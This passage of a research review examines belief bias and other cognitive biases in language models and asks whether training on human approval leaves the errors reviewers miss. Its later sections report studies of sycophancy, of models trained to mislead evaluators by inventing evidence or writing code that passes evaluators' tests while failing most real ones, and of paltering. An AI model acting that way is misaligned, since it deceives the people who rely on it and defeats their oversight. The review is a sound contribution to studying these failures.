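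Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the models' content effects. Models may copy the bad arguments that people write. Alternatively, they may learn to expect believable statements because most of what people write is believable, so expecting it usually improves next-word prediction. This could happen even if nobody in the training text reasoned badly. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right. If the second is, removing fallacies from the training text wouldn't be enough to fix the problem.

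### Choosing a conclusion instead of judging one

A model that drafts a document has to come up with conclusions as well as judge them. Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, came closer to testing this by giving models two premises and nine options, one of which was "Nothing follows". They used Pythia and Llama models, which are also outdated now.

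They then counted how often a model gave a believable conclusion when the correct one was unbelievable, and how often it did the reverse. The rates were 22% and 12% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and 52% and 35% for the small Pythia model. Some of these errors are ordinary mistakes that happen to change the believability, so the gap between the two rates is a better measure of belief bias than either rate alone.

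Both people and models had trouble recognising when no conclusion follows from the premises. A review of six earlier studies found that people are right about 41% of the time in such cases. The best of the 12 models was right 32.5% of the time, and Llama 3 8B less than 1%. Of the conclusions that Llama 3 8B wrongly drew in these cases, 83% fitted a rule of thumb that psychologists proposed in 1935, which is that people choose a conclusion that sounds like the premises. For example, if a premise contains "some", they choose a conclusion that also contains "some".

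Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared which argument forms are hard for people and for models. Among the 27 forms with a valid conclusion, people's accuracy ranges from 90% on one to 1% on another. The correlation between the human and model rankings ranged from 0.10 for the smallest model to 0.87 for the largest instruction-tuned Llama 3. That model did slightly better with unbelievable conclusions than with believable ones (57% against 54%). A model can therefore do badly on the same forms as people without sharing their belief bias, and a reviewer could miss its errors because the logic is difficult.

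The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B further on syllogisms made of nonsense words, whose conclusions are neither believable nor unbelievable. Its accuracy rose from under 1% to 97% on premises from which nothing follows, and from 53% to 99% on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Training can evidently reduce this model's belief bias.

### Validity and believability inside a model

In October 2025, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the source of the bias inside the models. They used 1,280 syllogisms and ten Qwen and Gemma models of up to 32 billion parameters. The next table shows the percentage of arguments that two of the models accepted, converted from the paper's accuracy figures for comparison with the students' answers from 1983. Each model answered either directly or after writing out its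 reasoning step by step.

| | Qwen2.5 32B, direct | Qwen2.5 32B, with steps | Qwen3 14B, direct | Qwen3 14B, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 61% | 93% | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, believable | 33% | 13% | 9% | 1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 2% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

When they answered directly, both models did worst on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and wrongly rejected 39% of them. The students did worst on invalid arguments with believable conclusions. So people and models can both have belief bias but make most of their mistakes on different kinds of arguments. Writing out the steps helped the models with both kinds, but Qwen2.5 still accepted 13% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, which people are most likely to accept too.

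The researchers scored the bias by averaging the accuracy lost on valid arguments when the conclusion is unbelievable and the accuracy lost on invalid arguments when it is believable. For Qwen2.5 answering directly, these losses are 39 and 31 percentage points, which average to about 35 points, reported as 0.348. A score of 0 means that believability makes no difference, and 1 means that it determines every answer.

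Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers as the model processes text. The researchers averaged these lists over the arguments that a model classified as valid, then subtracted the average for those it classified as invalid. The result is a direction that points from "invalid" towards "valid". They built a second direction, which represents plausibility, in the same way from single statements that the model classified as true or false.

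The models' directions for validity and plausibility were similar. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, they scored between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models. Validity scored only between −0.17 and 0.13 against two unrelated distinctions, such as harmful versus harmless requests. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in some of the later layers also flipped many of the models' verdicts on validity. This is better evidence than the similarity alone because it shows that the plausibility direction affects the answer. Across models and prompts, a rise of 0.1 in similarity went with a rise of about 0.06 in the bias score.

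To separate the two, the researchers subtracted a model's average internal state when judging statements from its average internal state when judging arguments. They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to one layer while the model judged arguments directly. Qwen2.5's bias score fell from 0.348 to 0.072, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 81.6% to 82.2%. Qwen3's bias score fell from 0.213 to 0.043. They report Qwen3's new accuracy as 96.70%, exactly its accuracy with written steps, so that figure may be an error. They chose the layer that worked best, so the results may overstate how well the method works.

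Written steps also reduced the bias, but the two directions remained about as similar as before. The steps seem to help a model get around the confusion without removing it. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the confusion comes from training text, where valid arguments usually have true premises and therefore true conclusions.

### How much of the bias is left

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 on 160 arguments. On average, accuracy was 10.8 points higher when an argument's validity matched the believability of its conclusion than when the two conflicted. The gap was under 2 points for four of the best models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 28 points for the "thinking" version of Qwen3-Next, a reasoning model.

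The 28-point gap probably has little to do with belief. Half of the arguments used nonsense words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues counted all nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 58 of the 78 conflict items are valid, compared with 18 of the other 82. A model that rejected every argument would therefore be right on 26% of the conflict items and 78% of the others, a gap of 52 points without any belief bias. The Qwen model accepted 43% of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones. If it accepted arguments at those rates regardless of content, the gap would be about 30 points, close to the 28 they found.

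The best models' scores are more informative, because a model that is almost always right can show little bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 99% of the conflict items, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 98% or more, and DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 on about 92%. Stronger models have since come out, so the bias on textbook syllogisms is probably close to zero in the best models.

Smaller models still show the content effect. In 2026, SemEval, a workshop where teams compete on language-processing tasks, ran a contest on judging syllogisms by their form. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a high content effect in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached 96% accuracy with a slightly larger model by training it on arguments with placeholders instead of the names of real things, much as the earlier team had done with nonsense words. Fu, He and colleagues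 (2026) got a perfect score on the English part with a program that identifies each argument's form, partly using a language model, and then checks validity by looking up the form in a table of the 24 valid ones.

Writing out its reasoning doesn't always stop a model from accepting a bad argument with a believable conclusion. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that wrote logical-sounding steps to support a plausible conclusion that didn't follow. One model introduced an invalid argument as "a classic example of a valid deductive argument". A reviewer who reads such steps may be more convinced than one who sees only the answer.

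All of these tests ask the model directly whether an argument is valid or which conclusion follows. As with false presuppositions, success on the direct question may not carry over to other tasks. A model that judges syllogisms almost perfectly might still write an invalid argument in a long report when it hasn't been asked to check its logic, and these experiments don't measure how often that happens.

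### Would a reviewer miss the error?

None of the studies described here tested how people review arguments written by a model. The 1983 experiment comes closest, because the students judged finished arguments, much as reviewers do. They accepted between 66% and 92% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. But they were students reading about unfamiliar topics, and a reviewer who knows a model wrote the text may be more suspicious.

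The number of bad arguments that both model and reviewer accept depends heavily on the model. Out of 100 invalid arguments with believable conclusions, Qwen2.5 accepted about 33 when it answered directly. If reviewers were as easily persuaded as the students and made their mistakes independently of the model, they would accept roughly 22 to 30 of those 33 and correct the other 3 to 11. The item-by-item correlation that Lampinen and colleagues found suggests that reviewers would correct even fewer, at least with models like those they tested. Having Qwen2.5 write out its steps reduces the 33 to 13, which removes more errors than the reviewer would. Qwen3 with written steps accepted only 1, which leaves almost no errors for a reviewer to miss.

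Even when people and models are both biased, the reviewer will miss the error only if both find the same conclusion believable. Models learn what is plausible from human writing, so models and reviewers will often agree. Popular myths may be an exception, because many recent models reject them. A bad argument that we use only 10% of our brains might persuade the reviewer but not the model. On a specialised topic, the model might have learned a common assumption that an expert reviewer knows is wrong, which would give the expert a reason to look at the argument more closely.

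If selective scrutiny is the right explanation, reviewers would spend any extra time on the conclusions they already doubt. Flagging the model's low-confidence answers could have the same drawback. The models that Lampinen and colleagues tested were generally less confident when a conclusion contradicted common beliefs, so the flags would point reviewers to answers they were already likely to check.

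Belief bias can also make a reviewer reject a surprising result that a model has correctly derived from premises the reviewer accepts. Students in the three experiments rejected between 38% and 54% of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. As models get better at logic, such wrongful rejections could come to outnumber the model errors that reviewers catch.

Changing reviewers' instructions takes little effort. A reviewer asked to check whether a report "makes sense" is in much the same position as the students who scored 4%. Asking whether each conclusion *necessarily* follows from the evidence given for it might reveal many more errors, though the mixed results with students are a reason not to count on it. Reviewers can also replace the terms in an argument, as with the mice and insects, to see whether the same form leads to an absurd conclusion.

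Software that checks logical form is a more independent safeguard, because its result doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is believable. But someone first has to turn the text into premises and a conclusion, and real documents often leave a premise out. In the flu example, the doctor may be assuming that almost everyone with a fever this week has flu. Adding that premise makes the argument reasonable, though not conclusive, and the reviewer then has to check whether the premise is true.

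## Which other cognitive biases do models share with people, and where do they come from?

Psychologists have described dozens of biases in people besides belief bias, and researchers have looked for many of them in language models, with results that differ from one bias to the next. An irrelevant number can shift a model's answer towards it, as it does with people, at least when the answer is a matter of judgement. Some older models also made the same mistakes as people when ordering stock. But newer models rarely get classic trick questions wrong, and on some tests their bias runs in the opposite direction from people's. Both pretraining and later training seem to contribute to these biases, and researchers disagree about which matters more.

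### Three biases in one file

Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying a new drug that expires at the end of the season. A model drafts a recommendation from the file, and a pharmacist who has read the same file reviews the draft.

A question that tests for anchoring might read, "Do you want to reserve more than 74% of the refrigerator for this drug? How much will you reserve?" The 74% is arbitrary, but anchoring tends to pull people's answers up towards it. This example is modelled on a question in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which presents 30,000 tests covering 30 biases.

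The file also lists a 90% survival rate for patients who take the drug. A 10% death rate is the same fact but sounds worse. A *framing effect* occurs when someone's choice depends on which of two equivalent descriptions they read.

Finally, the hospital must decide how many doses to order. Each dose costs $3 and brings in $12 if a patient needs it, and leftover doses are worthless. Patients will need between 1 and 300 doses, with every number equally likely. An extra dose is worth ordering if the chance of using it is at least 3/12, or 25%. The best order is 225, because the chance that patients will need more than that is 25%. If each dose cost $9, the chance would have to be at least 75%, and the best order would be 75. In both cases, people tend to order too close to the average of 150, a bias called *pull to centre*. Researchers call the task the *newsvendor problem*, after a seller who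 has to buy newspapers before knowing how many will sell.

Amoei and colleagues advise clinicians to record their own judgement before seeing the model's. That would not remove these biases, because the pharmacist would still have read the 74% and the survival rate before recording a judgement.

### Anchoring and framing in newer models

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on five of Malberg and colleagues' scenarios for each of six biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and one designed to trigger the bias. On average, an anchor moved the models' answers towards it by 16% of the scale, or 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and all seven models showed the effect.

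Framing moved the answers by about a third of the scale, but in the opposite direction from people's. All seven models also leaned the opposite way from people on loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains), though the five scenarios varied too much to establish a general effect. Malberg and colleagues, by contrast, found that models generally leaned the same way as people. Kraishan used newer models, far fewer scenarios and a different scoring method, and can't tell which explains the difference. No people answered the scenarios, so the study can't show whether anchoring is as strong in the models as in human reviewers.

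More reasoning didn't reduce the biases. Claude Haiku 4.5's overall score stayed about the same as its reasoning grew from nothing to several hundred tokens. GPT-5.1 produced only about 117 reasoning tokens whatever limit Kraishan set, so the experiment barely tested longer reasoning. Telling models to restate every number in the question before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but by less than 10%.

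Anchoring affected the newest models less on factual questions. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (November 2026), Jhang asked models to estimate 50 quantities after showing them a number 1.5 times too high or too low. Jhang told the models that the number came from a random-number generator. The small Qwen3 8B scored about 0.95 on an index where 0 means the number had no effect and 1 means estimates moved in full proportion to it. The number had only a small effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

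GPT-6.1 Sol had already learned many of the answers, so an anchor had little room to influence it. No one can know in advance what share of a refrigerator to reserve, so a good score on factual questions may not carry over to that question. Research on earlier models is also divided. Jhang cites two studies that found less anchoring in reasoning models and one that found it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were told to ignore the anchor.

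Wording can also shift models' choices in the same direction as people's. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between standard and premium versions of everyday products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade as when it presented it as a routine replacement. Neither larger size nor written reasoning reliably reduced the effect.

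Sun and colleagues were testing a theory that such prompts make people care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both changes. A model and a reviewer may therefore lean the same way on average but for different reasons, and they may make mistakes on different products.

### Ordering too close to the average

The costs and demand in the hospital's file come from *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025), in which three models placed orders over 15 rounds. After each round, the models learned the demand and their profit. The table shows their average orders beside those of people in an experiment from 2000.

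| | Each unit costs 3 | Each unit costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 |
| People | 177 | 134 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |

When units were cheap, GPT-4 and people showed a similar bias, ordering 43 and 48 too few. When units were expensive, GPT-4 ordered 100 too many and people 59 too many. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on human text may strengthen human habits. But people cut their orders by 43 when the cost tripled, while GPT-4 cut its order by only 7. GPT-4 seems to have ordered slightly more than the average demand whatever the cost, which happened to make its error close to people's when units were cheap and larger than theirs when units were expensive.

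The exaggerated error also costs much more. With cheap units, an order of 182 earns about 4% less on average than the best order. With expensive units, the best order earns about 114 on average and the typical human order of 134 earns about 46. An order of 175 loses about 84.

In an interview for CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?*, Chen says that GPT-4 would calculate the best order quantity and then reject it, citing risks even when every possible order made a profit. A reviewer could have found the best quantity by reading the model's reasoning. The models also overreacted to the latest demand figure. In the most volatile scenario, they kept changing their orders to follow it, while people did so less than 40% of the time.

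All three models are now outdated. Chen says newer ones still show biases, sometimes for different reasons, but gives no figures in the interview. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol designed a rule for restocking inventory that closely resembles one published by specialists. Designing a rule is a different task from choosing an order quantity, so this doesn't show how much the model would order if a pharmacist asked it.

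### Do biases fade as models improve?

If a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, when is the cave half full? Many people say day 30, but the answer is day 59. For *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski wrote 150 puzzles like this and gave them to people and to ten OpenAI models.

The earliest models rarely gave the tempting wrong answer because they could hardly process the questions. The last GPT-3 version before ChatGPT gave it 80% of the time, compared with 55% for people. The rate fell to 15% in ChatGPT-3.5 and 0% in ChatGPT-4, which got 96% of the puzzles right. Writing out the steps can't fully explain the improvement, since ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right when limited to a short answer.

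*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, however, tested older models on a different set of reasoning tasks and found that most of their wrong answers did not match a known human bias. GPT-3.5 gave the most wrong answers that matched one, but these made up only 21.7% of its responses.

The *conjunction fallacy* has also become less common in models. People commit it when, for example, they judge that someone is more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than to have the job. Jhang cites a study in which GPT-5 made this error in 18.8% of judgements and people in 58.5%. *OptimismBench* (2026) found no such errors in English from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini Flash 3.

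A model can still pass a familiar version of the problem and fail a new one. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev chose the right answer in all 500 runs of the original problem and the wrong answer in all 500 runs of an edited version. Jev may have learned the answer to the original because it is famous, without learning the rule behind it. A hospital that tested only the original problem would misjudge the model.

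Developers can reward right answers to trick questions in training, but many decisions have no right answer. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work in which GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with objective answers but showed stronger human-like biases on questions of preference.

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, a 2025 study in *PNAS*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared the moral choices of people with those of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models had a stronger *omission bias* than people, meaning a preference for doing nothing over acting. They also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, which people did not. Such a model might say no when asked whether a patient should receive a treatment, and no again when asked whether to withhold it. A reviewer who tried both wordings would see the contradiction.

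### Pretraining, tuning and chance

Models could pick up a bias from the text they are pretrained on or from the examples and ratings that developers use afterwards. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after *instruction tuning*, which is further training on examples of requests and good responses. One test was for the *certainty effect*, people's tendency to prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, even though the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. When neither prize is certain, people tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000.

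The bias score measures how much more often a model picks the $3,000 option when that option is certain. It rose from 0.03 to 0.29 in Mistral and from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5. It was 0 in the original GPT-3, 0.24 in an instruction-tuned version and 0.67 in a later version also trained on human feedback. Belief bias also grew in all three families. Another bias, in which adding a clearly worse third option changes people's choice between the other two, rose in some models and fell in others.

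A low score before tuning doesn't prove that the bias was absent. A model that barely follows the question may choose the same option regardless of the odds, which also gives a score of 0. Tuning could then reveal a tendency that pretraining had already created.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate these explanations by swapping the tuning data. They tuned copies of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on either OLMo's original tuning data or T5's. They repeated each of the four combinations with three *random seeds*, which change details such as the order of the examples, and scored the models on 32 biases. Models tuned on the same data should have similar scores if biases come mainly from tuning, while models built on the same base should have similar scores if biases come mainly from pretraining.

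Models with the same base were more alike than models with the same tuning data. On a measure where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means no separation, grouping by base scored 0.104, by tuning data 0.028 and at random 0.014. Tuned versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, also grouped by base. Results also varied by random seed. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another, though averaging over the seeds recovered much of the pattern.

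Even 0.104 is a low score, so the base model explains only part of the pattern. The two base models also differ in size, architecture and training text, any of which could account for the result. To save computing power, the researchers trained a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model, which may have limited how much tuning could change. Tuning can still change biases in models that end up alike. OLMo's score on one measure of belief bias rose from close to zero before its original tuning to 0.53 after it.

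The *PNAS* study points more to tuning. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both the omission bias and the tendency to say no, while the pretrained version and a version tuned on data from psychology experiments showed neither. The two findings are compatible if pretraining shapes a model's overall pattern of biases and chatbot training adds or strengthens particular ones. But the *PNAS* comparison used only one base model, so it can't show whether the same tuning would affect others the same way.

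Models can also copy a bias from the prompt. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and a Qwen model that people preferred 12 units of one currency to 11 units of another of equal value. This preference only reflects wanting more money, but the models then favoured the first currency. Given scientific papers on loss aversion, the models became more loss-averse when the papers reported stronger effects, even though the papers called it a bias. The prompt told the models to use only the information provided, so they may partly have been following that instruction. A hospital file that records what colleagues ordered last year could similarly influence the model, and perhaps the pharmacist too.

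### Which biases would a reviewer notice?

Few studies give people and models the same task and compare the size of their biases, so only some of the results fit neatly into groups.

| Compared with people | Bias | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, similar size | Ordering too little when units are cheap | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| Same direction, stronger | Ordering too much when units are expensive | GPT-4, GPT-4o, LLaMA-8B |
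| Same direction, stronger | Preferring to do nothing in moral dilemmas | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and others |
| Weaker or absent | Tempting wrong answers to puzzles | ChatGPT-4 |
| Weaker or absent | Conjunction fallacy | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Reversed | Framing, in Kraishan's five scenarios | GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and others |

Anchoring on matters of judgement and the effect of shopping prompts go in the same direction in models as in people, but no people answered the same questions, so it is unknown whether these effects are equal or stronger in models. Only two outdated models, on one task, showed a bias of the same size as people's.

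The size matters because a reviewer can't see the model's error directly, only how far its answer is from the one they expected. Suppose the pharmacist would order the average amount that people ordered in the 2000 experiment. When doses are cheap, the pharmacist expects about 177 and GPT-4 recommends 182. The recommendation seems to confirm the pharmacist's estimate, although both are more than 40 too low. When doses are expensive, the pharmacist expects 134 and GPT-4 recommends 175, a large enough difference to question.

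If the pharmacist noticed the difference and replaced 175 with 134, the order would still be 59 too high. Biases in opposite directions would be easier to notice. If the model ordered 30 too few and the pharmacist would have ordered 30 too many, their answers would differ by 60, and the midpoint would be exactly right.

This reasoning assumes that reviewers have their own figure in mind, and none of these studies tested whether they notice such gaps. A pharmacist who only asks whether 175 sounds reasonable may well accept it. Working out the 25% or 75% rule from the costs would expose the error in either case, even if the pharmacist's first guess was as far off as the model's.

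## Does training on human approval leave the errors that people miss?

Developers use human raters to train mistakes out of a model, but raters can mark down only the mistakes they notice. Training doesn't penalize the mistakes they overlook, so those should make up a growing share of the errors that remain. The people who later review the model's work resemble the raters and will tend to overlook the same things. Experiments support parts of this argument, but the best-known experiment has serious flaws, and preference training also removes many errors.

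### The argument in numbers

Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 100 answers, 5 of kind A (such as sums that don't add up) and 5 of kind B (popular misconceptions). Raters catch 80% of the A errors and 20% of the B errors. If training removes errors in proportion to how often raters catch them, 1 A error and 4 B errors remain. The table shows what happens when a reviewer who catches each kind at the same rate as the raters checks the answers. In the last column, raters like answers with B errors, so training increases those errors from 5 to 8.

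| | Before training | After training | After training that rewards B errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A errors | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B errors | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 5 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Share caught | 50% | 32% | 27% |

In the middle column, total errors halve while the share that the reviewer catches falls from 50% to 32%. Users are still better off, because 3.4 errors get past the reviewer instead of 5. Training does harm only if B errors rise above 6, where the reviewer would miss as many errors as before. So it matters a great deal whether raters merely overlook B errors or prefer answers that contain them.

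### What raters prefer

A model is *sycophantic* if it tends to agree with what the user says or assumes, even when the user is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a cause in human ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that crowd workers had rated by picking the more helpful answer in each pair, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer the raters chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

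The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions. For each, they paired a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the user with one that corrected the user and explained why. Crowd workers without internet access usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. Claude 2's *reward model*, which predicts ratings, gave a higher score to the sycophantic answer for 45% of the hardest ones. Each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so ordinary ones would probably have done worse. The experiment can't show whether raters who chose the sycophantic answer already held the misconception or were persuaded by the answer.

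More recent work finds that the preference for answers that agree with the user is weak overall and varies between groups of raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did, and subtracted how often it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. Some of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment.

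Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. That would fit the large figure for Chatbot Arena, where users rate answers to their own questions, but the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions to raters.

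### How a small preference grows

Shapira and colleagues also work out how training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. The reward model scores each answer, and in the standard version, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. If raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 60% of the time, the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

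In the idealised case, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly the developers favour high scores, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A model that originally agreed with the user's false belief half the time would agree 60% of the time at β = 1 and 84% at β = 4. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would still agree only 5% of the time at β = 4, so training reduces accuracy only slightly if the model already gives the right answer almost every time.

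Training on human approval increases corrections when raters prefer them. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions to which they had added a user's wrong suggestion or objection. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. On the rest, corrections scored higher. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on the first set of questions and less so on the second. If training on approval leaves the errors that people miss, the first set should contain more of the mistakes that people themselves make, but the study didn't compare the questions with people's own beliefs.

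### Learning to convince evaluators

The most direct test of the selection argument is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which measured how often models were right, and how often people thought they were, before and after training on approval. The test is now mainly of historical interest because its models are long obsolete.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had 10 minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether the model's work came from before or after training.

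For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had noticed that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests, so they imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| | Reading, judgements of arguments | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
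|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. In the reading task, evaluators more often said they were 100% confident in a wrong answer. In the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. These figures are rough because the payment scheme discouraged people from answering "unsure".

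After training, the reading model was better at inventing evidence and defended its wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, the program written before training was clearly organised and passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and evaluators could easily find its fault. The program written after training was disorganised and passed only 26.8%, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote, and they accepted it.

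Wen and colleagues repeated the training with an accurate reward, given only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose far less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than this kind of training, caused the problem. The programming result is clearer evidence than the reading result. In the reading task, the accurate reward did not depend on the argument, and evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure", so some of the improvement may come from worse explanations.

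The reading experiments had a more basic problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all. The model being trained therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and could improve its score only by making its answers more convincing.

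When Chandna and colleagues gave a newer model and the reward model the full passages, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did this only for the Chatbot Arena version and did not repeat the human evaluation. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming experiment were also cut off. The 2024 results therefore show that training on approval can produce convincing errors when the reward can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in practice. A rater who compares two answers on an unfamiliar subject without looking anything up is in much the same position as the reward model that lacked the full passages.

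Raters may also miss answers that mislead without saying anything false. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating, while four kinds of misleading language became more common on a test called Marketplace. One was *paltering*, using true statements to create a false impression. A reviewer who checked each sentence separately might find nothing wrong with a paltering answer, as with advice built on a false presupposition.

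### Sycophancy before preference training

In some models, ratings are probably not the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After instruction tuning, but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

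This doesn't fully rule out the raters as a cause. Developers often use stronger models to write the examples for instruction tuning, and those models have had preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that human approval may have influenced their three models in this indirect way.

The answer also depends on what researchers count as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that models that have only been pretrained already shift towards a claim in the prompt, and shift further when the claim comes from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects comes mostly from later training, and in some models it is already common after instruction tuning.

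*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes more of the problem to preference training, at least in OLMo 3, one of the models Yang and colleagues tested. But training the model on the preferred answers and not the rejected ones produced less than half of the increase. The problem can therefore depend on how developers train on comparisons as well as on what raters like.

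### Automatic checkers and AI raters

Rewarding answers that software can check, such as code that passes its tests, replaces the raters' blind spots with the checker's. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that if a checker accepts some wrong answers, the reward can rise while correctness falls. The information available during training generally isn't enough to detect this, so someone has to audit a sample of answers for correctness. The two easy tests in the 2024 programming experiment were a checker that accepted some wrong answers.

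Training against even an accurate checker can make the remaining errors harder for people to find. Kirchner and Chen (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that rewarding models only for correct answers to school maths problems could make their written solutions harder to follow. They then trained models to write correct solutions that a smaller model would accept, which helped people under time pressure judge the solutions more accurately. People were less accurate when judging solutions from models trained to write wrong solutions that the smaller model would accept.

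Training with checkable rewards may not reduce sycophancy either. In tests by Yang and colleagues, OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 11.7 points more often after this stage, a bigger increase than from any earlier stage. The same stage added only 1.5 points in Tülu 3.

Some developers replace human raters with a language model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges have different biases from people, including in how they respond to long answers, and warns that correcting one bias can push training towards another. The judge's instructions also affect the trained model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The trained model wrongly agreed with users about 3 points more often than one whose judge played these values down. The researchers had picked values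 likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

Replacing human raters with AI judges could let human reviewers catch more of the remaining errors if the judges miss different errors from people. It would help much less if the judges have learned the same misconceptions from human text. None of these studies compared the errors left by AI judges with the errors that human reviewers miss.

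### The net effect

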